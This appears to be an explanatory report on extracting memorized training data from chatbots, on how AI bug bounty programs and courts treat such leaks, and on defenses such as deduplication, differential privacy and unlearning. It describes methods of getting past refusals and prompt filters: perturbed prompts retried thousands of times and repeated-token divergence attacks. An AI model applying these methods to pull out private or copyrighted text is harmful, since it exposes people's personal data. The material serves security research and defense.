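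A company's chatbot is harder to test because an outsider can't see its probabilities or control how it picks words. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it, using thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, the researchers retried the instruction with random misspellings, odd capitals and shuffled words, up to 10,000 times, until one version worked. They supplied no text from the book beyond the opening, but often asked the model to continue hundreds of times. They counted only near-verbatim passages with at least 100 matching words, to exclude coincidences.

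The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the requests for more text.

| Model | Attempts to get past the refusal | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
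| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorized. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it produced more when the researchers started again at each chapter and retried after refusals. *Harry Potter* was also unusually easy to extract. Most runs on copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*.

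Ahmed and colleagues treated the result like a security flaw. They notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on September 9, 2025, and the first three acknowledged the report. By November 29, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface, but companies routinely retire old models, and the researchers do not link the removal to their report. They do not mention a bounty or a severity grade.

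### The disputed 90 percent

The most striking numbers, which also have the weakest evidence, come from a fine-tuning experiment that DeepLearning.AI described. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) gave three fine-tuned models plot summaries of 81 books and collected 100 attempts at each excerpt. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books.

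Cooper, who co-wrote both of the other book studies, considers the measurement invalid. Liu and colleagues counted a word as reproduced if it fell within any run of five matching words in any attempt, whereas the usual threshold is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A run such as "two cups on the table", Cooper's example, could easily be a coincidence, especially when the summary has already mentioned the cups. Liu and colleagues removed five-word runs that also appeared in the summary, but a capable model can rebuild a sentence from words scattered through its prompt. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, they reported coverage of 20 to 51 percent even though no single attempt matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.

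The revised paper by Liu and colleagues partly answers this by breaking down the matches by length. When they fine-tuned the models on one author and tested them on others, average coverage was 48.5 percent, but only 5.6 percent of the covered words, or roughly 3 percent of the text, were in runs of more than 50 words. They also compared the books with output about unrelated books and found few chance matches, but this doesn't test whether a summary revealed the wording of its own book.

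So the near-total figure is not a reliable measure of memorization. Cooper does accept the long passages as genuine extraction. GPT-4o produced runs of more than 50 words that together covered 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. The method is still a very poor way to steal a book, because the attacker must already have the book to write the summaries and to pick the matching fragments out of the output. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o part of the experiment alone cost about $11,500.

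### What courts have made of memorized text

Judges disagree about whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it, which is a different question from whether its output discloses a secret.

The music rights organization GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On November 11, 2025, the Munich regional court ruled that both the lyrics memorized in the model and the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers were reproductions under copyright law, according to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (2025). The judges found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models and that they didn't need to settle how memorization works in detail, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). OpenAI relied on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. The court rejected this defense because memorized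 lyrics serve no continuing analysis, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. OpenAI has appealed.

The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026, in a case about six well-known German songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared Suno's model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores an inexact version of a work.

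A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. The photo agency Getty Images argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its pictures. The judge held that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory). Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and the case went before the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Liu and colleagues suggest that the London court might have decided differently if it had seen evidence that the model retained copies. If so, the two courts may disagree mainly about what the models had memorized, and less about the law.

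American judges have mostly considered memorization as part of fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In June 2025, judges in separate cases against Anthropic and Meta found that training on books could be fair use. Neither group of authors had shown that the model could reproduce substantial parts of their books. The Meta judge treated memorization only as a possible threat to book sales, according to Taylor Wessing. The outcome of that case is consistent with later measurements by Cooper and colleagues, who found that none of their 14 models could recite even half a percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey.

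One part of the fair use argument does concern security. When authors sued Google over its scans of millions of books, they warned that hackers might steal the full texts. The appeals court found in 2015 that Google protected the scans well and ruled in its favor. Liu and colleagues argue that an AI company could weaken its own fair use defense by failing to stop its model from reciting books. The harm would still be lost sales, but the company has a good reason to want to hear about new methods of extracting books, and perhaps to pay for them. That reason hardly justifies paying for each recited passage.

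*The New York Times* has sued OpenAI and Microsoft, partly over ChatGPT's near-verbatim copies of its articles. In a February 2024 court filing, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products, and that this person had needed tens of thousands of attempts and exploited a bug. The case was still pending in November 2026, according to the nonprofit Authors Alliance.

OpenAI's language in that filing is in tension with the exclusion in its bounty rules of the same year but does not contradict it, since a company can want to fix a defect that exposes no secret. The number of attempts matters for different reasons in court and in a bounty program. In court, a high number helps OpenAI argue that ordinary users would never see the articles and that the person who extracted them shares the blame. Cooper and colleagues likewise think the case against a developer is weaker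 if a plaintiff's lawyer had to run thousands of prompts. The Munich court used the same reasoning to hold OpenAI responsible, rather than its users, because simple prompts had produced the lyrics, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. Researchers in a bounty program are supposed to attack the product, so needing many attempts would make a finding less severe but would not put them at fault.

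### Works that are both copyrighted and confidential

Some copyrighted works are also secret. No program explains how it would treat them, but the rules on sensitive data suggest an answer for three hypothetical cases.

If a novelist pastes an unfinished manuscript into a chatbot, and the company's next model is trained on that conversation and reproduces a chapter for a stranger, the finding could qualify because the chapter is unpublished. Microsoft's definitions would cover it like any other private chat. Google would also have to consider the text sensitive, which is less certain for a love scene than for a medical history, although a leaked ending could reduce the author's sales. Once the novel is published, there is no longer a case for a bounty, even though the copyright is unchanged.

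Open-source code is copyrighted, and a model that reproduces it without the required notice may break the license, but this reveals no secret because the code is already public. Revealing a bank's private code for approving payments would let a thief study it for weaknesses. Microsoft classes such code as confidential, so reconstructing it from Copilot's model could earn up to $4,000. Google would probably accept the finding too if the report explained what an attacker could do with the code.

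A paywalled database is the hardest of the three cases. Suppose a publisher sells subscriptions to its summaries of court decisions, and a model recites some of them from its training data. The publisher restricts access only to collect a fee, and the harm to it is lost sales, so this is most likely a copyright matter, although Google has never said whether "non-public" covers text that anyone can buy. The answer would change if the database held credit histories and the publisher sold access only to approved lenders, because the people in those records would have lost confidentiality, whoever owned the copyright.

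If a software error in a live connection to the database instead let nonsubscribers see the summaries, the flaw would be an ordinary access control failure, like the Meta bug. Most security programs would accept a report of it, even if every summary were harmless.

In all of these cases, a researcher gains little by mentioning copyright, and leading with it gives triage staff a written reason to send the report to the feedback form. A report describes a breach of confidentiality if it explains who was supposed to have access to the text and how the model gave it to someone else.

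## How can a researcher prove a leak and stay within the rules?

A report that a chatbot revealed somebody's private number is worthless if the model made the number up. Models often write convincing names, addresses and phone numbers because the format is easy to learn. "Dana Whitlock, 555-0142" looks the same whether the model memorized it from her website or made it up. This particular number is suspicious because North American phone companies set aside 555-0100 to 555-0199 for fiction, and a model that invents a number may well produce one from that range.

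Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, collected phone numbers from models trained on the Pile, which includes emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, and checked which numbers appeared in those emails. Only 15 of the 939 numbers that GPT-Neo 1.3B produced did. A few others may have come from elsewhere in the Pile, but the model probably invented most of the rest. When ChatGPT was tested with the divergence attack, 85.8 percent of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details contained real ones. The studies counted different things, so the gap is hard to interpret, but a vendor can't assume that a plausible number is real.

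OpenAI's July 2024 rules list "getting the model to pretend to give you answers to secrets" among the hallucinations that earn no reward. Someone who asks ChatGPT for an OpenAI administrator's password may well get a string that looks like one.

Microsoft requires sufficient confidence but doesn't give a figure. It also requires that the attacker needed the model to make the copy, which would presumably exclude a work email address that anyone could guess from the employee's name and the company's usual format.

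### The odds of a lucky guess

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot for the home phone number of a friend who has agreed to the test, and the answer is correct. The model could have guessed the area code from the friend's city, but the other seven digits leave about eight million possibilities, since the first of them can't be 0 or 1. A correct answer on the first attempt is therefore strong evidence that the number reached the model somehow.

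The evidence weakens if the researcher made many attempts. With $n$ independent random guesses, the chance of at least one correct answer is

$$P = 1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^n.$$

Asking about each of 1,000 people 100 times gives 100,000 guesses and about a 1 percent chance of at least one hit by luck. With ten million guesses, the chance is 63 percent. A report that mentions only the hit is misleading, so the researcher should always state the number of attempts.

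The number also has to belong to the person named in the model's output. Getting an answer when calling it proves very little. If phone companies have assigned three million of the ten million numbers in an area code, three in ten invented numbers with that area code will reach somebody.

### Matching output against the web

Longer text is easier to verify, because a model is very unlikely to produce several sentences of someone else's prose by chance. The simplest method is to search online for a distinctive phrase in quotation marks. Searching by hand is slow, so Nasr and colleagues automated the check for ChatGPT. They combined four public training collections into about nine terabytes of text and indexed it with a suffix array.

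A suffix array lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the order is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. To check whether "nan" occurs in the word, a program can compare it with the middle of the list, discard the half that can't contain it, and repeat until it finds "nana", which starts with "nan". Even with nine trillion positions, this takes a little over 40 steps.

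The index for ChatGPT took up 45 terabytes, and building it and running all the searches took three weeks on one very large computer. Few bounty hunters could do the same, so most will have to rely on a search engine.

Nasr and colleagues chose their 50-token threshold by checking news articles written after the collections were made. Apart from quotations, they found no accidental overlaps longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. A phone number is far shorter than 50 tokens, so a researcher should compare the whole passage around it, such as an email signature with a name, job title and address. The matching web page should also be older than the model's training data, since people post chatbot output online and a newer page may be a copy of it.

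Failing to find a match proves little, since even the nine terabytes of data lacked about half of the matches the team found by searching the web by hand.

A common test, which gives the model the beginning of a passage and checks whether it completes the rest, can also mislead, because a model may complete text that wasn't in its training data word for word. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 percent of the sequences. Many of these had near duplicates in the data, and others followed a pattern, such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial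 matches, the share fell to about 1 percent.

Proving which copy of a document a model trained on matters less for a bounty than for a lawsuit over that document. If a model recites a patient's record because it trained on a slightly different copy, the patient's private information is still exposed. Predictable patterns make a leak harder to prove, though, because a model can continue a series of invoice numbers without having seen the next one.

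### Membership inference

Membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training data, is weaker evidence than extraction. The test usually relies on the model predicting the text unusually well. Even a perfect test would reveal only whether the record was included, and an outsider can't show that the test is reliable.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains that a convincing test needs a known false positive rate, which is how often it would wrongly conclude that a model had trained on the text. Measuring that rate would require training the same model repeatedly without the text. This is impractical for outsiders because they don't know the rest of the training data, and training a large model even once is extremely expensive.

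The substitutes researchers have tried don't solve this. One is to compare an article with others published after the model's training ended, but the newer articles cover newer events, and the model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. Another is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have written about Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on her books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because the web has many reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter.

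Researchers keep improving these tests, but the strongest attacks depend on training comparison models. Those attacks are unavailable to a bounty hunter who can query one finished model and can't train any others. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes this situation.

Google used the term loosely in 2023 to include extraction, which is understandable because a successful extraction establishes membership. If a model writes out a long private letter, the letter was almost certainly in its training data. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues accept verbatim extraction as sound proof.

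### Planting a string

Zhang and colleagues recommend a way around the false positive problem, which is to plant a random string before the model trains. The tester picks a string $x$ at random from a set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible strings and puts it where the developer will collect it. Later, the tester ranks all the strings in the set by how easily the model predicts them. If the model never trained on $x$, it has no reason to favor it, so

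$$P(x \text{ ranks in the top } k) \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

A random nine-digit identifier has a billion possible values, so the chance that the planted one ranks in the top ten by luck is at most one in 100 million. Chatbots often don't show the probabilities needed for this ranking, but the evidence is about as good if the model writes out the string in response to a prompt that doesn't contain it.

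Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding the string in the code of a web page, where a crawler will read it but people won't. That shows that a developer collected the page. For a bounty, a better test is to put the string in private chats on the researcher's own account, with training allowed in the settings, and then try to extract it from the next model using a second account. Success would show that nonpublic text had reached that account, while exposing only the researcher's own data.

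Getting the model to memorize the string is difficult. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that a standard membership test found no meaningful signal for ordinary text that models had rarely seen in training. GPT-2 memorized its Reddit links reliably only after 33 repetitions. A researcher could paste the string into hundreds of chats, but the vendor might reply that no ordinary user does this. The researcher might also wait a year for the next model and find nothing.

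### Did the assistant just look it up?

In May 2026 a Gizmodo reporter asked several chatbots for the reporter's own phone number. ChatGPT gave one that the reporter had used for many years but no longer had. The person named can reliably tell whether a number is right. The outdated number might have come from an old training set, or from an old directory page, since ChatGPT can search the web while it answers. Some assistants also save details from a user's earlier chats.

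Makhlouf and colleagues also tested an attack on systems that fetch documents from a database before answering. The attacker gives the system part of a document and measures how closely the answer resembles the rest. A close match suggests that the document is in the database. But a model without a database could produce the same match if it was trained on the document, so a researcher can't tell from the match alone whether the text came from the database or the training data.

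The best precaution is to remove other sources the output could have come from. A researcher can query the model through the developer interface with no search tool attached. Otherwise, they can turn search off, use a new account and save any links the assistant cites. They can also publish a harmless page containing a random string after the model's training has ended. If the assistant can repeat the string, it is searching the web. Search may still be on if it can't, because the page may not have been indexed. Asking the assistant whether it looked something up doesn't help, because it may make up that answer too.

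### Once every hundred times

A vendor usually tries to reproduce a finding before accepting it. Brown and Jaycox, reviewing the first year of Google's AI bounties, wrote that even a well-written report with a clear screen recording was sometimes not enough to do this. Closely related models respond differently, fine-tuning changes over time, and the same model may vary its answer to the same prompt. When an attempt fails, Google's staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behavior "just happens about once every hundred times".

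The arithmetic shows how much work this last possibility involves. If an output appears with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95 percent chance, the staff need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.01$, this comes to 299 tries. A researcher who stopped at 100 would have a 37 percent chance of missing something that happens once in a hundred tries on average.

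| How often the output appears | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 88% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2% |

The researcher often doesn't know the true rate either. One success in 100 tries is compatible with a rate of one in 1,000, and at that rate, 299 more tries would have only about a 25% chance of producing even one more success.

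OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires attacks that hijack a user's AI agent to work at least half the time. OpenAI doesn't mention extraction in that context. If it used the same standard for extraction, few individual passages would pass, because more than 93 percent of the memorized passages in the ChatGPT study came out only once.

But the method leaked personal details far more reliably than it reproduced any one passage. Memorized personal details appeared in 16.9 percent of the outputs that Nasr and colleagues checked. If new outputs had the same rate, 17 of them would give a 95 percent chance of seeing somebody's details, though probably not the same person's. So a researcher usually has a stronger case when reporting a prompt and its success rate than when reporting one person's phone number. The vendor then has to check each new output against its training data, because only the vendor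 can.

### Proof that disqualifies the finding

Researchers usually prove memorization by finding a web page that contains the same text as the model's output. But that page is also the vendor's strongest reason not to pay, because it suggests that the text is public and therefore ineligible for a bounty.

The conflict affects even the research statistics. Nasr and colleagues treated an apparent personal detail as a hallucination if they found no match for it in the web collection. Most of these details probably were hallucinations, or came from public pages that the collection lacked. But they would also have treated a phone number from a private file as a hallucination, since it wouldn't be on the web. The method is therefore worst at recognizing the findings a bounty program is most likely to pay for.

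Text from a deleted page partly solves this problem. A dated copy from the page's owner proves that the text existed, and evidence of when the owner took the page down supports a claim that the text is no longer public, unless a public archive still holds the page.

The person named can help more, by confirming that the number is theirs and saying whether they have ever published it. If they haven't, a search finds nothing, and the model gave the right seven digits on the first try with web search off, that would be strong evidence of a nonpublic leak, even without a matching document. It isn't conclusive, because people forget where they have left their number and friends may have posted it. This approach works best when the researcher has asked for the person's consent beforehand, because contacting a stranger afterward means telling them that a chatbot has revealed their details, possibly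 before the vendor has had time to respond.

Only the vendor can settle both questions at once, because it can search its training data for the passage and see whether the source was a public page, a licensed archive or a user's chat. The researcher has to trust the answer, and a company that would rather not pay has some reason to conclude that the text was public. Still, OpenAI's 2024 rules commit the company to cooperating with researchers in "understanding and validating" their reports, and OpenAI has confirmed an extraction at least once.

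Breitenbach and Wood (2024) describe that case in *Bye Bye Bye*. They worked for the file storage company Dropbox, which used OpenAI's models in its products. By January 2024 OpenAI was blocking prompts that repeated a single token, so they tried repeating strings of two tokens. When they repeated "jq_THREADS" 2,048 times, GPT-3.5 produced text from the public documentation of jq, a free programming tool. A longer prompt, which repeated "/goto maiden" 12,000 times, made GPT-4 reproduce part of the Book of Genesis, though not every time.

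Breitenbach and Wood described the jq match as more than 100 tokens in sequence, but by their own count it was four separate stretches, the longest of which was 43 tokens, below the 50-token threshold in the ChatGPT study. The GPT-4 output was also close, but not identical, to one English translation of the Bible. The matches were persuasive, but OpenAI's confirmation made the case much stronger. Breitenbach and Wood reported both findings on January 24 to the email address that OpenAI's rules give for academic research, and OpenAI soon confirmed them as training data extraction vulnerabilities.

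Both texts were public, so OpenAI evidently considered extracting public text a flaw worth confirming. Breitenbach and Wood don't mention a payment.

### Stop, report and delete

Measuring a leak takes many samples, but the vendors' rules require researchers to stop almost immediately. OpenAI's July 2024 rules prohibit using other people's data. If a vulnerability exposes such data, the researcher must stop testing, report it at once and delete all copies. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's security page still referred researchers to the bounty program for detailed rules. According to SecurityWeek, the Safety Bug Bounty follows the security program's rules with some additions.

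If read literally, these rules would have stopped the ChatGPT study at the first stranger's email signature, before anyone could calculate how often personal details appeared. A researcher also can't tell at first glance whether the rules apply. A phone number in the output may be invented or already listed on a business's home page, and the researcher has to use the data further to find out.

Microsoft's rules for security testing are stricter still. As of July 2026, they listed "extracting training data" as an example of accessing data without explicit permission, which Microsoft prohibits. Yet its bounty program pays up to $4,000 for reconstructing training data from Copilot. The same example also lists model weights, system logs and configuration files, so Microsoft may have had server break-ins in mind. The bounty's scope may also count as permission. But Microsoft doesn't explain how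 the rules and the bounty fit together, so a careful researcher would ask before collecting samples.

Microsoft also bans researchers from using a vulnerability beyond an initial proof of concept and from using other people's credentials, even ones already leaked publicly. A researcher who extracts an access key from Copilot therefore can't test it, although a key known to work would be much better evidence than an untested string.

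The Dropbox case suggests a way to gather evidence within these limits. A researcher can measure how often an attack works using harmless text, such as software documentation, old poems or planted strings. A script can stop the run as soon as an output contains something that looks like a phone number or home address. The researcher then sends that output through the vendor's private reporting channel, along with the exact prompt, model version, settings, time and number of attempts, and deletes their own copy. The vendor's staff can then run the other 299 tries on their own system.

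Any public account of the finding should leave out the personal details. Replacing a phone number with a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that can't be directly reversed, isn't enough, because anyone who knows the area code can hash all ten million possible numbers on an ordinary laptop and see which one matches. Blacking out the number is safer, though readers then have to trust the researcher, as they do with the Windows key that Figueroa redacted.

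### What safe harbor covers

A researcher also has to consider the ordinary terms of use. Shortly after the ChatGPT study came out, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT had begun to flag requests to repeat a word forever as violations. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* reported a milder warning that the request "may violate our content policy or terms of service", and noted that the terms did not explicitly prohibit repetition. An automatic warning is weak evidence that a user has broken a contract, but it could still worry someone whose work depends on the account.

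OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules override its other agreements where they conflict. They extend safe harbor to research on model issues, even though OpenAI normally pays nothing for reports of them. This protection covers only research that follows the rules, so someone who keeps sampling after a stranger's details appear may lose it. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has exceptions for educational and scientific work, and Brown and Jaycox describe the policy as complementary to the bounty rules.

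In January 2026, HackerOne launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they bypass its technical protections. The company also exempts them from terms of service that would interfere with the research, and if someone else takes legal action against them, it will make known that they acted in good faith.

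The statement's examples of conduct that may not count as good faith include "unnecessary damage to systems or exfiltration of sensitive data", which is a problem for researchers who extract data. If "unnecessary" applies to both damage and exfiltration, a researcher who takes only the minimum needed for proof is probably safe. If it applies only to damage, any extraction of sensitive data could fall outside the protection, including the kind that Google's 2023 criteria invited.

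The protection also binds only the company that adopts it, and only for systems that company owns or controls. Someone who tests Copilot running on an OpenAI model may need permission from two companies. Someone who tests ChatGPT for a reward from 0DIN presumably can't rely on Mozilla's permission, since Mozilla doesn't own ChatGPT. The protection also doesn't bind the people whose details are exposed.

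The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer told CyberScoop that the AI safe harbor builds on that change. HackerOne's definition also covers any "unintended outcome" of an AI system, which helps a researcher if the vendor regards the finding as a privacy or quality problem instead of a security flaw.

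Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) has called on policymakers to make such protection a priority. Its policy brief reports that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws, and that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. HackerOne's framework addresses part of this problem, but companies can choose whether to adopt it. HackerOne advises researchers to ask the company before doing anything that might fall outside its definition of good faith. A researcher who plans to run hundreds of queries that may return strangers' phone numbers has good reason to ask.

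## Can a vendor fix memorization, and what counts as a new finding?

By the time the ChatGPT study came out, OpenAI was blocking at least some requests to repeat a word forever, but the memorized text was still in the model. Nasr and colleagues described the difference using two terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is one way of using it. The repeated-word prompt was an exploit, while the vulnerability was that ChatGPT had memorized a lot of text and could be made to abandon its chat behavior.

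They compared this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field, such as the user name, and a careless website runs them. The site's owner can block every entry containing "drop table", the command that deletes a table, but an attacker can usually find another command that works. The full fix is to rewrite the site so that it never treats a visitor's text as a command. Nobody has a fix that complete for memorization, though several remedies reduce it.

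### Blocking the prompt

OpenAI's first filter caught only repeated single tokens. By January 29, 2024, five days after Breitenbach and Wood reported their two-token strings, OpenAI was blocking those too. That is fast for any kind of software, but the company had only added to its list of forbidden prompts.

Yona and colleagues found a way around any filter that looks for exact repetition. In LLaMA-2, the part of the model that detects the opening of a text handles tokens in groups, and a run of different tokens from the same group can disrupt it in much the same way as one repeated token. They call this a cluster attack, but they did not measure how much training data it extracts.

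They also repaired the model itself. Their patch targets a neuron responsible for the abnormally large values. It records the neuron's value at the second token, where the value is normal, and copies it to every later position. When asked to repeat "company", a patched model kept repeating it. The patch had little effect on scores across five standard tests on three models, where the largest drop was 1.8 points and the largest gain was about 1 point.

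This patch removes one cause of the model's tendency to diverge, which is half of the vulnerability that Nasr and colleagues described. The model still retains everything it had memorized, and another method could extract it.

### Cleaning the training data

A developer can reduce memorization by deleting repeated passages before training, since repetition is a major cause. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on deduplication software, reports that Lee and colleagues cut verbatim memorization roughly tenfold in 2022 by removing exact repeats. Such repeats can be common, and in one collection of news articles they made up 18.6 percent of the text.

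Near copies are harder to remove. Each one contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Suppose 20 directories carry an advertisement for Dana Whitlock, the imaginary plumber, and each has reworded it slightly. Software that looks only for long identical passages may leave all 20 in place, and the model is then trained on the equivalent of

$$1 + 0.8 \times 19 \approx 16$$

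exact copies. Such cases are common. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) examined repeated passages in the Pile and found that about 10 percent of them had more near copies than exact ones. That is a minimum, because the search covered only passages that also had exact duplicates.

Developers can also filter personal details out of training data, as Google does with "certain personal information" for its Gemma models. Such filters work best on details with a recognizable format. They will catch most email addresses, but a letter about somebody's divorce may contain nothing for them to match.

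Removing some people's details can also expose other people's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia articles, each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the result. They sent the model 25,000 prompts, recorded the addresses it produced, deleted them from the data and fine-tuned the original model again. The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but the same prompts now produced different ones. It took four rounds before the model produced no more addresses.

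Five models retrained on the unchanged data revealed fewer distinct addresses, so chance differences between training runs don't explain this. The newly exposed addresses had already been close to being extractable, because the model predicted them better than the addresses that were never extracted.

Adding data had a larger effect. A model fine-tuned on half of the addresses revealed 57 of them, while a model fine-tuned on all of them revealed 283. Some addresses became extractable only after the model trained on later text that shared a name with them. Of 177 such cases, all but 10 disappeared when the researchers removed the overlapping text. The experiments used small models and one type of personal detail, so the numbers may not apply to a commercial chatbot. But they suggest that a vendor can't safely assume that deleting one reported record leaves everyone else's risk unchanged.

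Deleting a passage doesn't always stop a model from completing it, either, as Liu and colleagues found when partial matches stayed in the data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only remedy here that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one piece of training data can change the finished model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in a single protected unit, such as one passage, and let $M$ be a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

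$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta.$$

The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much the two probabilities may differ, and smaller values give more privacy. The second parameter, $\delta$, lets them exceed that limit by a tiny amount.

Developers usually do this by changing the training step. They calculate the adjustment each passage would make to the model, shrink any that exceed a fixed size, add the adjustments together, and add random noise to the total. The size limit keeps any single passage from changing the model much, and the noise obscures the change it does make.

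Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee has $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, and the protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, if a model trained without Dana's page would write the seven digits of her phone number correctly once in ten million tries, a model trained with the page would do so at most about 7.4 times in ten million. This holds for every possible prompt.

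Google tested the model for discoverable memorization on about a million training samples and detected none, even counting near matches. Every earlier Gemma model had shown some memorization.

The guarantee is weaker, though, when the same text occurs more than once. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For seven copies the factor is $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, so the bound on Dana's number rises from 7.4 in ten million to about 12 percent. That is a worst case, not a prediction, but it means the guarantee offers little protection to someone whose details are on many pages. Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues raise the same difficulty in *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, a report on a November 2025 seminar, where they say it is unclear whether a developer should protect a document, everything belonging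 to one user, or a secret that several people share.

Differential privacy also reduces a model's quality. Google judged VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2, against 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B and 6.0 for GPT-2. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of what the models wrote was factually correct. VaultGemma averaged 43.2 percent on AI topics and 39.5 percent on science topics, compared with 51.9 and 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 1B.

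Some of the gap may come from VaultGemma's older training recipe. But much of it is probably a direct result of the guarantee, which protects a rare historical fact in the same way as a private phone number because the training procedure can't distinguish what people would want the model to remember from what they wouldn't.

A vendor can use less compute by applying differential privacy only when fine-tuning an already trained model. This protects the fine-tuning data but leaves everything the model memorized earlier exposed.

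### Refusals and output filters

A vendor can train a finished model to decline requests for personal details or long quotations. Refusals make extraction harder, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in the *Harry Potter* test, but the ChatGPT study showed that alignment can hide memorized text without removing it.

An output filter is software outside the model that checks each answer against the vendor's index of the training text before the user sees it. It blocks any answer that contains a long enough run of matching tokens. Unlike a prompt filter, it works whatever prompt produced the text, so it would have stopped most of the verbatim passages in the ChatGPT study.

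An exact-match filter also misses passages with small changes, which is the point of *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. This may matter often, because approximate memorization was roughly 24 times as common as exact memorization in Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report*. Google counts a 50-token passage as approximately memorized if up to five tokens (10 percent) differ. Five evenly spaced changes leave no identical run longer than eight tokens, so a filter that looks for 50 matching tokens in a row would let the passage through.

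Lowering the threshold to eight tokens would block many ordinary sentences, and a phone number may be even shorter. A vendor can instead block everything that looks like a phone number, but then the chatbot can't give a customer the number on Dana's own website. Blocking just the numbers that people have complained about is more precise, but it helps only those people, and a user may still get around it by asking for the digits as words.

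The filter also has to run on the vendor's servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model. Vendors could use it when someone asks for erasure under privacy law. The thorough version, exact unlearning, deletes the data and retrains the model from scratch. Because this is so expensive, researchers have developed approximate methods that adjust the existing parameters.

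Shallow tests can make these methods look better than they are. *PrivUn* (2026) tested models that had supposedly forgotten personal details, including some from Enron emails. Attackers recovered less than 1 percent of those details in a shallow test, but 50 to 70 percent in tests that reached traces deeper in the model. Forgetting one set of details also affected related ones, but not along obvious connections such as who knew whom, so a vendor can't easily predict which other details will change.

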